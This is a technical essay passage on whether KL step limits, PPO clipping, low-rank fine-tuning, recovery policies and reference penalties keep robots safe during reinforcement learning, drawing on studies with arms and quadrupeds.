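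Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, tried to account for the shift in states. They also limit the KL divergence between successive policies, but they bound the probability of failure over a whole trial. To cover the shift, their bound adds the same term as CPO's bound on cost overruns, with ε now measuring the effect on the future risk of failure. At γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, this term is 120ε, which exceeds 100% unless ε is below about 0.008. Including the states therefore makes the prediction sounder, but it is usually too loose to set a torque limit at the step size used on the PR2.

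Their robots also had a second protection, a learned critic trained to overestimate the risk of each action. If the estimate was too high, the robot drew another action, up to 100 times. Across five simulated tasks, the method cut failures by up to half compared with earlier approaches. Screening actions probably accounts for much of this reduction, since it can reject a risky action before the robot takes it and doesn't depend on how similar the policy is to the last one.

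A force limit can work in the same way. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) describes a UR3e arm that learned to fit industrial connectors together, a task in which exploration can easily produce destructive forces. The software allows large force commands while the arm moves freely and tightens the limit as soon as a sensor detects contact. The PR2's torque limit changed only between batches, so a policy that suddenly behaved badly kept the same limit until the batch ended.

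## Proximal policy optimisation: whether clipping keeps updates small

The cup-carrying robot's torque rule worked only because TRPO limits each update to a known KL divergence. Many robot policies are now trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has no step limit δ. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to get TRPO's reliability without its Fisher matrix and line search. PPO changes the surrogate objective so that, beyond a certain point, moving further from the old policy no longer increases the objective.

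### Two recorded torques

For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one:

ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

Every ratio is 1 before the update starts. TRPO's surrogate averages ρA over the data, where A is the advantage. PPO replaces each term with

min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ]

The clip function returns ρ unchanged if it is between 1−ε and 1+ε, and otherwise returns the nearer end of that range. The usual value of ε is 0.2. The table shows one term for a good torque (advantage +2) and one for a bad torque (advantage −2).

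| Ratio ρ | Good torque (A = +2) | Bad torque (A = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | −3.0 |

Making the good torque more likely raises its term until the ratio reaches 1.2, after which the term stays at 2.4. Making the bad torque less likely raises its term until the ratio falls to 0.8, after which that term is flat too. If an update instead makes the good torque less likely or the bad one more likely, the minimum in the formula preserves the term's slope, which pushes the ratio back towards 1. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) left the minimum out in a test in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and learning failed on all the simulated robots they tested.

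The same ε allows very different steps depending on which torque the robot happened to try, so it doesn't limit step size. Suppose ε is 0.2, the exploration noise stays the same and only the elbow's mean torque moves. A good torque one σ above the old mean reaches the upper clipping ratio of 1.2 when the mean has moved 0.20σ, a KL divergence of 0.02. A good torque three σ above the old mean reaches it after a shift of only 0.06σ. A bad torque exactly at the old mean doesn't reach the lower clipping ratio of 0.8 until the mean has moved 0.67σ, a divergence of 0.22.

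### How a ratio gets out of range

Once a term is flat, its gradient is zero, so it doesn't push that ratio further out or bring it back. Ratios can still leave the range for two reasons.

A single gradient step can overshoot the clipping range. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that all ratios equal 1 at the first step, so clipping has no effect on it. The length of that step depends on the slope of the surrogate and on the learning rate, the number that scales every gradient step, so it can push ratios well outside the range.

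The other reason is that all samples share one set of network weights. PPO typically makes ten passes over each batch, in small groups of samples, which can come to 320 gradient steps per policy update. A clipped sample contributes no gradient, but its ratio still changes when other samples change the weights. Wang and colleagues prove that if following the overall gradient would also increase the clipped sample's own unclipped term, a small step pushes its ratio further outside the clipping range. They checked a million samples on their benchmark tasks, and this condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of earlier steps, can make this drift worse.

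Even if clipping always kept the recorded action's ratio in range, it wouldn't limit the KL divergence. Wang and colleagues prove that with a Gaussian policy, the divergence in a state can still be arbitrarily large. For the elbow, suppose the old policy has a mean of 0 and a σ of 1, and the recorded torque is 1. A new policy with a mean of about 0.76 and a σ of 0.1 gives that torque the same probability density, so its ratio is 1. The KL divergence, with the old policy first, is about 76. The new policy has dropped nearly all the torques that the old one used, but the sample's ratio doesn't reflect this change.

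This is an extreme case, since a real batch contains thousands of samples and such a change would show up in most of them. The theorem shows that clipping does not guarantee any limit on the KL divergence, so the size of the steps in practice has to be measured.

### What the measurements found

Wang and colleagues trained PPO with ε = 0.2 on six simulated robots, ten times each. On three of them, a hopper, a walker and a reaching arm, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the clipping range at the end of an update. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on nearly all the tasks, although clipping is meant to keep them at or below 1.2.

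A small policy change can put 30% of ratios outside the clipping range. If the noise stays the same and the KL divergence is 0.02 in every state, about 31% of ratios fall outside the range just because some recorded actions are far from the mean. Even at TRPO's usual limit of 0.01, about 15% would. The ratios above 4 are harder to explain. With a uniform divergence of 0.02, the largest ratio in a batch of 2,048 samples should be about 2. The policy must therefore have changed considerably more in some states than in others, which an average divergence doesn't show.

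Engstrom and colleagues measured the probability ratios and the KL divergence while training a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios were consistently outside the clipping range, but with well-tuned versions of PPO the average KL divergence stayed small compared with the limit of 0.07 they used for TRPO on the same task. Standard PPO software includes at least nine details that the 2017 paper barely mentions or omits, such as rescaling rewards, limiting the size of gradients and gradually lowering the learning rate. With these details, the divergence peaked halfway through training and then fell. Without them, it kept rising, although the clipping was identical. A falling learning rate would produce that pattern, but the team tested it separately only for its effect on reward, so the experiment doesn't show which detail was responsible.

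They also removed the clipping and retuned the remaining settings. The table compares this version with standard PPO, and each score is an average over at least 80 trained policies.

| Simulated robot | Learning rate with clipping | Learning rate without | Score with clipping | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.0004 | 0.00007 | 3,292 | 2,867 |
| Hopper | 0.0003 | 0.00006 | 2,513 | 2,371 |
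| Humanoid | 0.00015 | 0.00002 | 806 | 831 |

The unclipped version did almost as well as standard PPO on the hopper and slightly better on the humanoid, with learning rates between a fifth and an eighth as large. The comparison somewhat favoured the unclipped version, because the search covered more of the other settings than it did for standard PPO.

Other experiments seem to contradict this. In the original paper, Schulman and colleagues scored each method on seven simulated tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result. PPO scored 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. Wang and colleagues also found that learning failed on every task when they removed the clipping or widened the clipping range to ε = 0.6. With the wider range, the divergence in the most-changed state reached 40 in some updates.

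The most likely explanation is the learning rate. Schulman and colleagues changed only the clipping in their comparison and kept the learning rate that suited PPO. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), Garg, Zhanson and colleagues removed the clipping and then retuned the learning rate, lowering it from 0.0003 to 0.00008. The average KL divergence between successive policies then stayed small throughout training on all eight simulated tasks, as it did with PPO. It stayed under control when they made 20 or 30 passes over each batch instead of ten, although rewards fell and training became unstable. Beyond 30 passes, successive policies often diverged.

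Garg and colleagues think clipping is useful for a different reason. As the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, a few samples get very large probability ratios and dominate the gradient, and clipping removes many of them. When the team instead used an average that resists outliers, PPO without clipping performed nearly as well as standard PPO on seven of the eight tasks.

Clipping restrains updates at the learning rates people normally use, but the size of an update also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. An engineer who only sets ε to 0.2 doesn't know what KL divergence to expect. That would be a serious problem for a rule like the PR2's, which needs a figure for how many actions the next update can change.

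The depth of the network also affects how well clipping limits updates. In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six simulated robots with networks of three and seven layers, keeping the other settings the same. They measured the average distance of the ratios from 1 in each batch and took the largest value from each training run. With three layers, this maximum was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks, but 2,547 and 3,690 on the other two. With seven layers, it ranged from 113 to 4,019, and performance collapsed on most tasks.

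For fresh actions drawn from the old policy, this average can't exceed 2, because it equals twice the total variation distance between the two policies. An average in the thousands means that the optimiser had made some recorded actions far more probable than before, even though clipping was in use throughout. In those states, the new policy must have had little in common with the old one.

### Repairs

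The simplest repair is to adjust the learning rate during training, lowering it when the measured KL divergence is well above a target and raising it when the divergence is well below. Schulman and colleagues did this for one of the methods they compared PPO with. They gave PPO itself a similar option, a penalty on the KL divergence whose weight doubles when the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves when it is less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01, that version scored 0.74, a little below clipping. Adaptive learning rates later became common in training legged robots, and Xie and colleagues credit them with making PPO more stable. They add almost no computation, but they control the average divergence only approximately and respond to a large step only after it has happened.

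Early stopping takes equally little computation. The software ends the passes over a batch as soon as the measured divergence exceeds a threshold. It doesn't undo the step that crossed the threshold, so a single bad step can still remain in the policy. The policy also misses whatever it would have learned from the remaining passes.

Wang and colleagues replace the flat part of the objective with a slope that moves the policy back towards the old one. In their final version, a KL penalty applies when the divergence at a sample's state exceeds about 0.03 and the sample's term in the objective has improved. This reduced the largest divergences, and the method still reached a set reward on the hopper and the walker in about 40% fewer time steps than PPO. Their theorem about improvement applies to a version they didn't run, which penalises the largest divergence across all states.

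Simple Policy Optimization, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, replaces the clip with

ρA − (|A|/2ε)(ρ − 1)²

For the good torque above, this term is 2.0 at a ratio of 1, peaks at 2.2 when the ratio is 1.2, and falls to 1.75 at 1.5. Every sample outside the range therefore pulls the policy back. In the team's tests with networks of three and seven layers, the average distance of the ratios from 1 never exceeded 0.194, which corresponds to a total variation of about 0.10. By this estimate from the batch, at most about a tenth of actions changed, though the method comes with no guarantee. Its return was lower than PPO's on three of the six tasks with the small network, but higher on all six with the large one.

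*Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization* (Zentner, Huang and colleagues, 2023) goes furthest in enforcing a limit on divergence. Its method, FixPO, first improves the policy under a KL penalty, which it adjusts continually to keep the largest divergence near a third of the limit. It then checks every state in the batch. If any state exceeds the limit, FixPO takes gradient steps aimed only at reducing the divergence and checks again, repeating this until every state is within the limit. On the walker, this took 5 to 10 gradient steps on top of 160.

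FixPO therefore limits how much the policy changes at every recorded state, which neither TRPO nor PPO does. The limit would apply in full to a robot's near-falls, however rare, as long as they appear in the batch. States that the old policy didn't visit remain unconstrained. The correction phase could in principle run forever, although Zentner and colleagues argue that reducing the learning rate would eventually end it.

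Its limits are also loose. Performance was about the same for any limit from 0.1 to 0.5, and those two values let the elbow's mean torque move by up to 0.45σ and 1.0σ respectively in one update. When the team left out the correction phase, rewards were higher on most tasks, but some runs did badly because the limit didn't hold reliably. Someone who judged the method by average reward alone might therefore drop the correction phase, which provides the guarantee.

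### Policies that aren't Gaussian

Clipping is harder to apply to diffusion policies, which have become popular for robots. A diffusion policy starts from a fixed point or random noise and refines it over several steps into an action. It can represent choices that a Gaussian can't, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right but never going straight at it. But many sequences of refinements can end in the same action. Computing the action's probability means adding up the probabilities of all these sequences, which is intractable, so PPO's ratio can't be computed directly.

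In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) train diffusion policies by regression on the slope of a learned value function. They add a trust-region term to the loss to stabilise the updates, and report that it adds little computation. They also describe another method, TruDi, that limits how much the whole sequence of refinement steps changes. The KL divergence between the old and new policies' final actions can't exceed the divergence between their sequences, so a limit on the sequences also limits the actions. This limit is stricter than necessary because it also counts changes in the refinement that don't affect the final action. TruDi builds on a method that has to store the intermediate steps, which takes a lot of memory when there are many of them.

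A KL limit also protects a robot less when the policy is this flexible. Unlike a Gaussian, a diffusion policy can add a rare, violent action without changing the rest of its behaviour. With the old policy first in the divergence, as in TRPO, a limit of 0.01 allows 1% of the new policy's commands to be arbitrary, or one every two seconds on average at fifty commands a second. Thilges and colleagues tested their method in simulation, where such commands matter much less than they would on a real arm next to a table.

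### From scratch on a real arm

In 2018 Mahmood and colleagues used TRPO and PPO to train a real UR5, an industrial arm with six joints, to reach for targets. The training started from scratch, and another team repeated the experiment in 2019. The software capped joint speeds and kept the arm within a bounded workspace.

Those protections work for any policy. With a cap of 0.3 radians per second and 25 commands a second, no joint can turn more than about 0.7 degrees between commands. An update that reversed the policy would send the arm slowly in the wrong direction until it reached the edge of its workspace.

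The step limit can't have kept the arm safe as the caps did, because a newly initialised network's commands are mostly noise, and staying close to that policy isn't safe. If the arm could run that first policy without harm, the caps were already sufficient when the policy was at its worst. Mahmood and colleagues also used the same arm to run two algorithms that don't restrain updates as TRPO and PPO do, which would have been reckless if the arm's safety had depended on that restraint.

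The step limit may still have helped the arm learn, and an arm whose policy improves steadily probably spends less time pressing against the edges of its workspace. But these experiments were designed to compare learning and did not measure that effect. The task was also reaching in free space, where mistakes have few consequences.

### Training in simulation

Most PPO training for robots now happens in simulators, partly because the algorithm needs so much data. A million time steps, the length of many of the runs above, would take about five and a half hours at fifty steps a second, which is feasible on a physical robot arm. At the same rate, the 590 million steps used to train Mestres and colleagues' squatting humanoid would take more than four months of continuous motion.

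A bad update in a simulator wastes computing time but doesn't damage hardware. Engineers can return to an earlier version of the policy or start again, so they can choose the size of updates purely for learning speed. Learning speed is a good reason to limit updates, and nearly all the evidence in this section supports it, but it has little to do with protecting hardware.

The robot never runs most of the policies produced during training. It receives one finished policy, which may be thousands of updates away from the network's random starting point. If each of a thousand updates moved the mean torque by 0.14σ in the same direction, the total shift would be about 140σ. Real updates partly cancel out, but a limit on each one is almost no help in predicting how the final policy will behave when it first runs on the robot. Engineers have to rely on tests, an accurate simulator and motor limits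 instead.

The original safety argument becomes relevant again when training continues on the robot after the transfer from simulation, because the robot then runs each updated policy, starting from one that already works reasonably well.

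## A quadruped learning to trot and jump: updates restricted to a few directions

*SLowRL*, released in March 2026, describes how a team tried to continue training a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on hardware with as few falls as possible. The robot's policy had already learned to trot and jump in a simulator. The team fine-tuned it with PPO but let the network's weights change in only a few directions, and added a second controller that catches the robot when it tips too far.

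### A correction of rank one

Each layer of a policy network multiplies its input x by a table of weights, W. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry in the table. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique from language models, freezes W and adds a correction built from two much smaller tables:

output = Wx + BAx

The team used rank one for its main results, so A is a single row of numbers and B is a single column. Ax is one number that measures how well the input matches the pattern in A. The layer multiplies B by that number and adds the result to its output. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a rank-one correction adjusts 1,024 numbers instead of the 262,144 weights adjusted in full fine-tuning. B starts at zero, so the first policy on the robot is exactly the one from the simulator.

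Low rank restricts the direction of a change but not its size. Suppose a one-layer policy turns two position errors, one at the elbow and one at the wrist, into two torques. If A is (2, 0) and B is (1, 0.5), an elbow error of 0.1 radians adds 0.2 newton-metres at the elbow and 0.1 at the wrist. The corrections to the two torques stay in the same two-to-one ratio whatever the errors are. Multiplying B by a thousand increases the corrections to 200 and 100 newton-metres, but the update still has rank one.

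Training can also change the directions of A and B at every update, but in each layer the total difference from the simulator's policy always has rank one. This restriction applies to all the updates together, whereas PPO's clipping restarts from the latest policy each time.

The team also had to adapt the critic, the network that estimates future reward. When they froze it and corrected only the policy, learning failed because the critic's estimates were still based on the simulator's physics.

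### Catching the robot

The second controller, a recovery policy, learned to reach a stable stand from a wide range of positions in simulations that randomly varied mass, friction and pushes. At every time step, the software checks the robot's state and switches from the main policy to the recovery policy if it predicts a violation, such as too much roll or pitch.

At this handover, a completely different policy takes control of the robot's joints from one time step to the next. This changes the robot's behaviour far more than any step limit would allow between updates, but it makes the robot safer because the engineers trained the second policy for exactly that situation.

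The table shows the average number of mechanical failures (falls, collisions or joint-limit violations) during fine-tuning, over four runs per method.

| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on all weights | 14.25 | 69 |
| PPO on all weights, with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-one PPO, with recovery policy | 0 | 2 |

The paper's text doesn't match these figures. It gives 27 failures for jumping with full fine-tuning and the recovery policy, and has a placeholder "x" where the 69 should be. It says the new method had no failures in any run, although the table shows an average of 2 for the jump. Elsewhere it describes the failure count as under 20. The three methods rank in the same order in the text and the table, but the exact numbers are not reliable.

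These failures almost certainly happened in simulation, although the table does not label them as such. The team moved the policy from one physics simulator to another with different contact physics, as a stand-in for moving it to a real robot. The paper reports no trotting on hardware.

All three methods used the same PPO settings apart from the learning rate, so clipping alone didn't prevent falls. The team never measured the size of the steps, so this doesn't prove that small steps are useless. They also deliberately chose a fragile starting policy, and the table doesn't show how often that policy failed without updates, so some of the 14.25 failures may not have been caused by the updates.

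The recovery policy prevented about half the failures in trotting and three quarters in jumping. Adding the low-rank restriction prevented nearly all the rest. Part of this further reduction may come from faster learning, since the low-rank method regained the original performance in 38% less time on the trot and 55% less on the jump. If failures occurred at a steady rate until performance recovered, the shorter learning time alone would reduce them from 7.5 to 4.7 on the trot and from 17.5 to 7.9 on the jump. The actual figures are much lower, so the restriction probably helped in another way too.

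The team suggests that low-rank updates filter out destabilising changes and so act as an implicit recovery policy. Testing this would require a fourth method, rank-one PPO without the recovery policy, which the comparison does not include.

### An hour of jumping on the real robot

The team reports results on the physical Go2 only for the jump. In 60 minutes, the low-rank method raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the same recovery policy levelled off near −15. The timing of the robot's foot contacts also became 9% more consistent. This is good evidence that the restriction speeds up learning on hardware. The results show little about safety, because the paper doesn't report how often the robot fell and has no comparison on the robot with a version that lacks the recovery policy.

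The team also measured smoothness by how much each command differed from the one before. Over fine-tuning, this difference fell by 88.9% on the trot with the low-rank method and by 38.9% with full fine-tuning. On the jump, it fell by 35.7% and 5.7%. Smoother commands should mean less wear, but they aren't evidence of smaller updates. The training could also adjust exploration noise, so if the low-rank runs reduced it faster, that alone would make their commands smoother.

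### Whether low rank keeps the policy close

*SLowRL* reports a learning rate of 0.01 for the low-rank method, ten times the 0.001 used for full fine-tuning. It reports no KL divergence or other distance between policies.

The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first applies to A and B and the second to W. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of language models by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. But *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* describes a common setup in which the two best rates are the same.

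*SLowRL* doesn't give its α, the scaling factor on the low-rank correction. A rough calculation shows that α determines whether the first low-rank step is smaller or larger than the first step of full fine-tuning. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each trained number moves by about the learning rate at each gradient step. If the entries of A start at around 0.04, a typical value for a layer with 512 inputs, the first low-rank step changes each of the layer's effective weights by about 0.0004α. The first step of full fine-tuning changes each by about 0.001. The low-rank step is therefore less than half as large with α = 1, and about 13 times larger with α = 32, the value Thinking Machines used.

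The best evidence on whether low rank limits a change in behaviour also comes from language models. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models with one to three billion parameters using GRPO, a relative of PPO. The KL divergence from the starting model grew with the rank, but at rank 16 it stayed at about a tenth of its value under full fine-tuning. When they removed the penalty on this divergence, the reward collapsed to zero under full fine-tuning but held steady at rank 16.

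So low-rank updates can keep a policy close to where it started. But these were single runs of 300 steps, and the comparison seems to have used the same learning rate for both methods. If LoRA needs a rate ten times higher to learn at full speed, its policy may have stayed closer partly because it was changing more slowly. The Go2's low-rank policy, by contrast, was trained at the higher rate.

Rottman and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the divergence, for a network with a single layer. It is Xeˣ, where

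X = C(2√r + √d + √k)²

Here r is the rank, d and k are the numbers of outputs and inputs, and C grows at least in proportion to the learning rate and the number of gradient steps. With 512 inputs and outputs, lowering the rank from 512 to 1 divides X by only 3.7, while a tenfold increase in the learning rate multiplies it by at least ten. The bound is meant as intuition, not as a prediction for deep networks, but it gives no reason to treat a low rank as a substitute for a step limit.

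Thinking Machines argues that reinforcement learning doesn't need many adjustable numbers because it gets very little information from each trial, perhaps one bit if the only feedback is success or failure. This could explain why a robot can learn with only one direction per layer. On the Go2, rank one did better than ranks 2, 4 and 8 after 75 minutes of training. The team chose that time because rank one had just reached its target, which favours rank one, but runs of 230 minutes gave the same result.

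This probably depends on how much the robot has to learn. In *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues (2026) used PPO to teach a simulated arm new tasks, starting from a policy that could pick up and place objects. Rank one was enough for opening a drawer or a window but often failed at putting a ball through a hoop, and the harder tasks needed ranks of about 2 to 8. The Go2 only had to do a familiar task under slightly different physics. A robot that has to learn something really new may need a higher rank, and would then lose some of whatever protection the restriction gives.

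### Falls before the first update

An earlier experiment gives clearer evidence for recovery policies. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a physical Unitree A1, another four-legged robot. A recovery policy took over when the robot's body was below 0.2 metres or above 0.3 metres, rolled or pitched by more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast.

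If the recovery policy returns control to the learning policy too early, the two alternate rapidly. In simulation, the software used a simplified model of the robot to predict what the learning policy would do over the next 0.16 seconds, and returned control only if the robot would stay clear of the danger zone. The real robot didn't have the computing power for this, so its recovery policy kept control for one second.

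*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports that the A1 learned a more efficient gait in 45 minutes and a narrow "catwalk" gait in 29 minutes, both from scratch and without falling. It fell four times in 28 minutes of practice at balancing on two legs, which started from a simulator-trained policy. During the efficient-gait training, the recovery policy's share of time steps dropped from 20% to almost nothing.

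The team left most rival methods, including TRPO, out of the hardware results because the robot couldn't complete the ten trials needed for one update without falling. Like the Kinova arm's shutdown, these falls happened without any update, which seriously undermines the idea that small updates keep a robot safe.

Recovery policies also have drawbacks. In simulated catwalk training, predicting twice as far ahead reduced falls from 335 to 204, but it made the recovery policy act two thirds more often and lowered the reward by 9%. Tightening the condition that triggers the recovery policy reduced falls only to 275 and cut the reward by more than half. In a simulated pacing task, 9.5% of trials ended in a fall, partly because the sudden switch to the recovery policy's different gait made the robot wobble.

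The recovery policy also creates a less obvious problem for the updates. PPO's probability ratio assumes that the old policy chose every recorded action. When the recovery policy chose some of them, the update adjusts the main policy as if it had made those choices itself. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the *SLowRL* team, corrects this by leaving those actions out of the gradient while still counting the rewards that followed. This gives an unbiased gradient for the two controllers acting together, because the recovery policy doesn't depend on the weights being trained and so its actions contribute nothing to the gradient.

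With this correction and a ready-made recovery controller, simulated robots fell less often during training than with standard PPO: 255 times less for a two-legged runner, 43 times for a four-legged "ant" and 21 times for a Unitree Go1. The method doesn't use low-rank updates, so a good recovery controller can prevent most falls without them. On the ant, however, 8.7% of the recovery controller's interventions ended in a fall. The guarantee also applies to the two controllers together, and Daneshmand and colleagues expect the recovery controller to stay active after training. A robot that has learned to rely on it may not be safe if it is removed.

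### Widening the range of motion

A robot can also avoid falls by making only small movements until it has learned more. *Grow Your Limits* (Smith, Cao and Levine, 2023) did this with a real Go1 that learned to walk from scratch. The policy set target angles for the joints. Whenever a target went outside a permitted range, the algorithm lowered the score it used to improve the policy, in proportion to the excess. The range widened a little at every time step.

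A second network learned to predict the robot's next state. When the prediction error went above a threshold, the range shrank by 10% and began widening again. So the robot moved more cautiously when something unexpected happened, such as a change in terrain.

After about 80 minutes of training, the robot reached 0.62 metres per second, compared with 0.44 when the range was fixed and narrow. Without any restriction, its movements were too violent for the team to collect even a small amount of data. In simulation, the widening range also led to far fewer falls than unrestricted learning. Smith and colleagues warn that their method isn't a proper safety mechanism because it doesn't aim to prevent every failure, and that preventing failures would matter more on a bigger robot.

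After a set number of gradient steps, the algorithm reset the networks to random weights and kept only the recorded data, a change that a step limit would forbid. Resetting helps a network keep learning when it has fitted its early data too closely. The reset also restarted the widening of the range. The robot's speed dipped, and training continued. The team doesn't report how often the robot fell just after a reset, so this is weak evidence that the reset was safe. But it shows that a small robot can survive a complete change of policy, at least when a penalty discourages large movements.

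### A hard limit on the weights

Hirschowitz and Ramos (2025), in *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, directly limit the size of changes to the weights. They start with a reasonably good PPO policy and make many copies, each with small random changes to its weights. Each copy runs one trial, and the algorithm moves the policy towards the changes that did best. They draw the random changes from a triangular distribution, which makes small changes most likely and keeps them all within a fixed radius. Evolution strategies usually use a normal distribution, which occasionally produces large changes.

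On three tasks with a simulated Franka arm, the typical success rate was 67% with PPO alone, 74% with normally distributed changes and 85% with triangular ones. The improvement was greatest for opening a drawer, where the average rose from 67% with PPO to 98% and results varied much less between runs.

The hard limit may not be why the triangular distribution worked better. A triangular distribution that ends at σ has a standard deviation of 0.41σ, while the normal distribution in the comparison had a standard deviation of σ, so the triangular changes were less than half as large on average. Normally distributed changes of that size might have worked just as well. Hirschowitz and Ramos also tuned the other settings for the triangular version.

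The paper compares the radius to a trust region, but the radius limits how much the weights change, not how much the arm's behaviour changes. The paper doesn't measure the distance between policies or any kind of damage. On a real arm, the method would have to run every randomly altered policy once, including the bad ones, before it could learn to avoid them.

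## Arms and humanoids held to a fixed starting policy: whether small steps add up

A step limit restricts each update but not the total change over a long series of updates. If each update's KL divergence is limited to δ = 0.01, one update can move the elbow's mean torque by 0.14σ, and a hundred updates in the same direction can move it by 14σ. The KL divergence between the first policy and the last is then 100. With n updates in the same direction, the total divergence is n²δ. Updates in random directions partly cancel out, and their total is typically about nδ, or 1 after a hundred updates. Training is closer to the same-direction case when the same change, such as a faster swing, keeps increasing the reward.

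This weakens the argument that small steps are safe, because that argument starts from an old policy that ran without harm. Each intermediate policy also ran on the robot, so in principle the argument can restart at every update. But each policy runs for only a few trials before the next update, so there is little evidence that it is safe.

### A boundary or a price

An engineer can instead keep the policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference policy below some value D. The reference is usually the policy the robot had before fine-tuning. If σ doesn't change, the elbow's mean torque then stays within σ√(2D) of its starting value, however many updates follow. For D = 0.5, that limit is 1σ.

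Most methods instead subtract a penalty from the objective, equal to β times the divergence. Suppose σ is 1 newton-metre and each extra newton-metre adds 4 to the predicted return. With β = 4, the best shift is 1 newton-metre. If each extra newton-metre added 40, the best shift would be 10 newton-metres, a divergence of 50. The penalty therefore discourages moving away from the reference, but a large enough reward can outweigh it at any distance.

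### Reaching for targets with a KUKA arm

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested a reference penalty on a real KUKA arm. They first trained a policy in simulation under a safety-cost budget. The simulator added 20% noise to the observations and varied the stiffness and damping of the joints between 10 and 1,000, so the policy had to work for many different arms. Training then continued on the real arm, with a penalty called elastic weight consolidation:

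(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is one of the network's weights and θᵢ* is its value at the end of simulation. Fᵢ measures how much that weight mattered in simulation. Weights that hardly affected the robot's actions can change freely, but changing important ones adds a large penalty.

The Fᵢ are the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix from Kakade's natural gradient. The team set λ = 1, which makes the penalty a rough estimate of the KL divergence from the simulator's policy. The estimate ignores interactions between weights. If 64 weights all have the same effect on an action and move together, the true divergence is 64 times the penalty. The Fᵢ are also averages over visited states, so changing weights that matter only in rare situations adds little to the penalty.

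The policy controlled two of the arm's joints, choosing a speed of up to 20 degrees per second for each one ten times a second. Its task was to bring the arm's tip to a target and keep it there. The reward at each time step was minus the distance to the target. A trial lasted ten seconds, but the software ended it early if the first joint reached 150 degrees from upright or the second reached 80. The safety cost of an early end was the distance to the target multiplied by the time remaining. This is a better measure of how badly the trial was spoiled than of danger, since the cost is almost zero if the arm hits a limit with its tip close to the target.

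On the real arm, the team trained the policy on four targets in turn, with ten updates per target and ten trials per update, for a total of 400 trials or at most 67 minutes of motion. They cut the cost budget to a tenth of its value in simulation and compared four versions of the training, with five runs of each. The last column of the table combines reward and safety cost.

| Training objective on the arm | Penalty for leaving the simulator's policy | Behaviour at the joint limits | Score over all four targets, against no further training |
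|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | No | Overshot and hit the limits | No better |
| Reward only | Yes | Overshot and hit the limits | No better |
| Reward and safety cost | No | Met the tighter budget on average | No better |
| Reward and safety cost | Yes | Met the tighter budget on average, but adapted more slowly | Better |

When the objective included only reward, the penalty didn't keep the arm within its limits. The policy learned to speed up and overshoot the target, even though the penalty held it close to a policy trained under a safety budget. Adding the safety cost to the objective prevented this, with or without the penalty.

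The penalty reduced forgetting. Without it, the policy fitted the current target but did clearly worse on the other three, and its performance dropped further with each switch of target. With the penalty, the policy performed nearly the same on all four targets, and important weights changed less than unimportant ones.

However, the simulator's policy itself hit the joint limits for some targets, and the penalty slowed the correction by keeping the new policy close to it. The hardware was in little danger anyway, because no joint could turn more than 2 degrees between commands and the task involved no risk of collision.

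In a harder test, the arm had to position a gripper around a 5-centimetre box without hitting the stand under it. After 100 practice trials with both the safety cost and the penalty, the grasp success rate on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost fell from 0.1 to zero. These figures come from only five runs. The test also had no version without the penalty, so it doesn't show what the penalty contributed.

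Simulations of damaged robots gave similar results. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) found that PPO with elastic weight consolidation forgot less than constrained policy optimisation but heavily violated the safety constraint. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to three tasks. In two of them, a simulated runner repeatedly lost and regained legs, with a cost for exceeding a speed limit. In the third, a simulated arm switched between household tasks, with a cost for tipping a coffee mug. The third method in the table also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward.

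| Simulated robot | Measure | PPO | PPO with weight penalty | PPO with weight penalty and safety penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | Safety cost | 7,368 | 6,423 | 393 |
| | Reward | 2,079 | 2,037 | 1,631 |
| Four-legged "ant" | Safety cost | 9,181 | 11,062 | 312 |
| | Reward | 3,282 | 3,645 | 2,690 |
| Arm with a mug | Safety cost | 112,210 | 130,253 | 25,014 |
| | Success rate | 89% | 88% | 14% |

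The weight penalty alone left the safety cost about as high as before, and on two tasks the average was higher. The arm's costs varied so much between runs that its increase may be due to chance. Adding the safety penalty cut costs sharply on all three tasks, but the arm then rarely completed its task. As on the KUKA, remembering an old skill and avoiding harm were separate problems.

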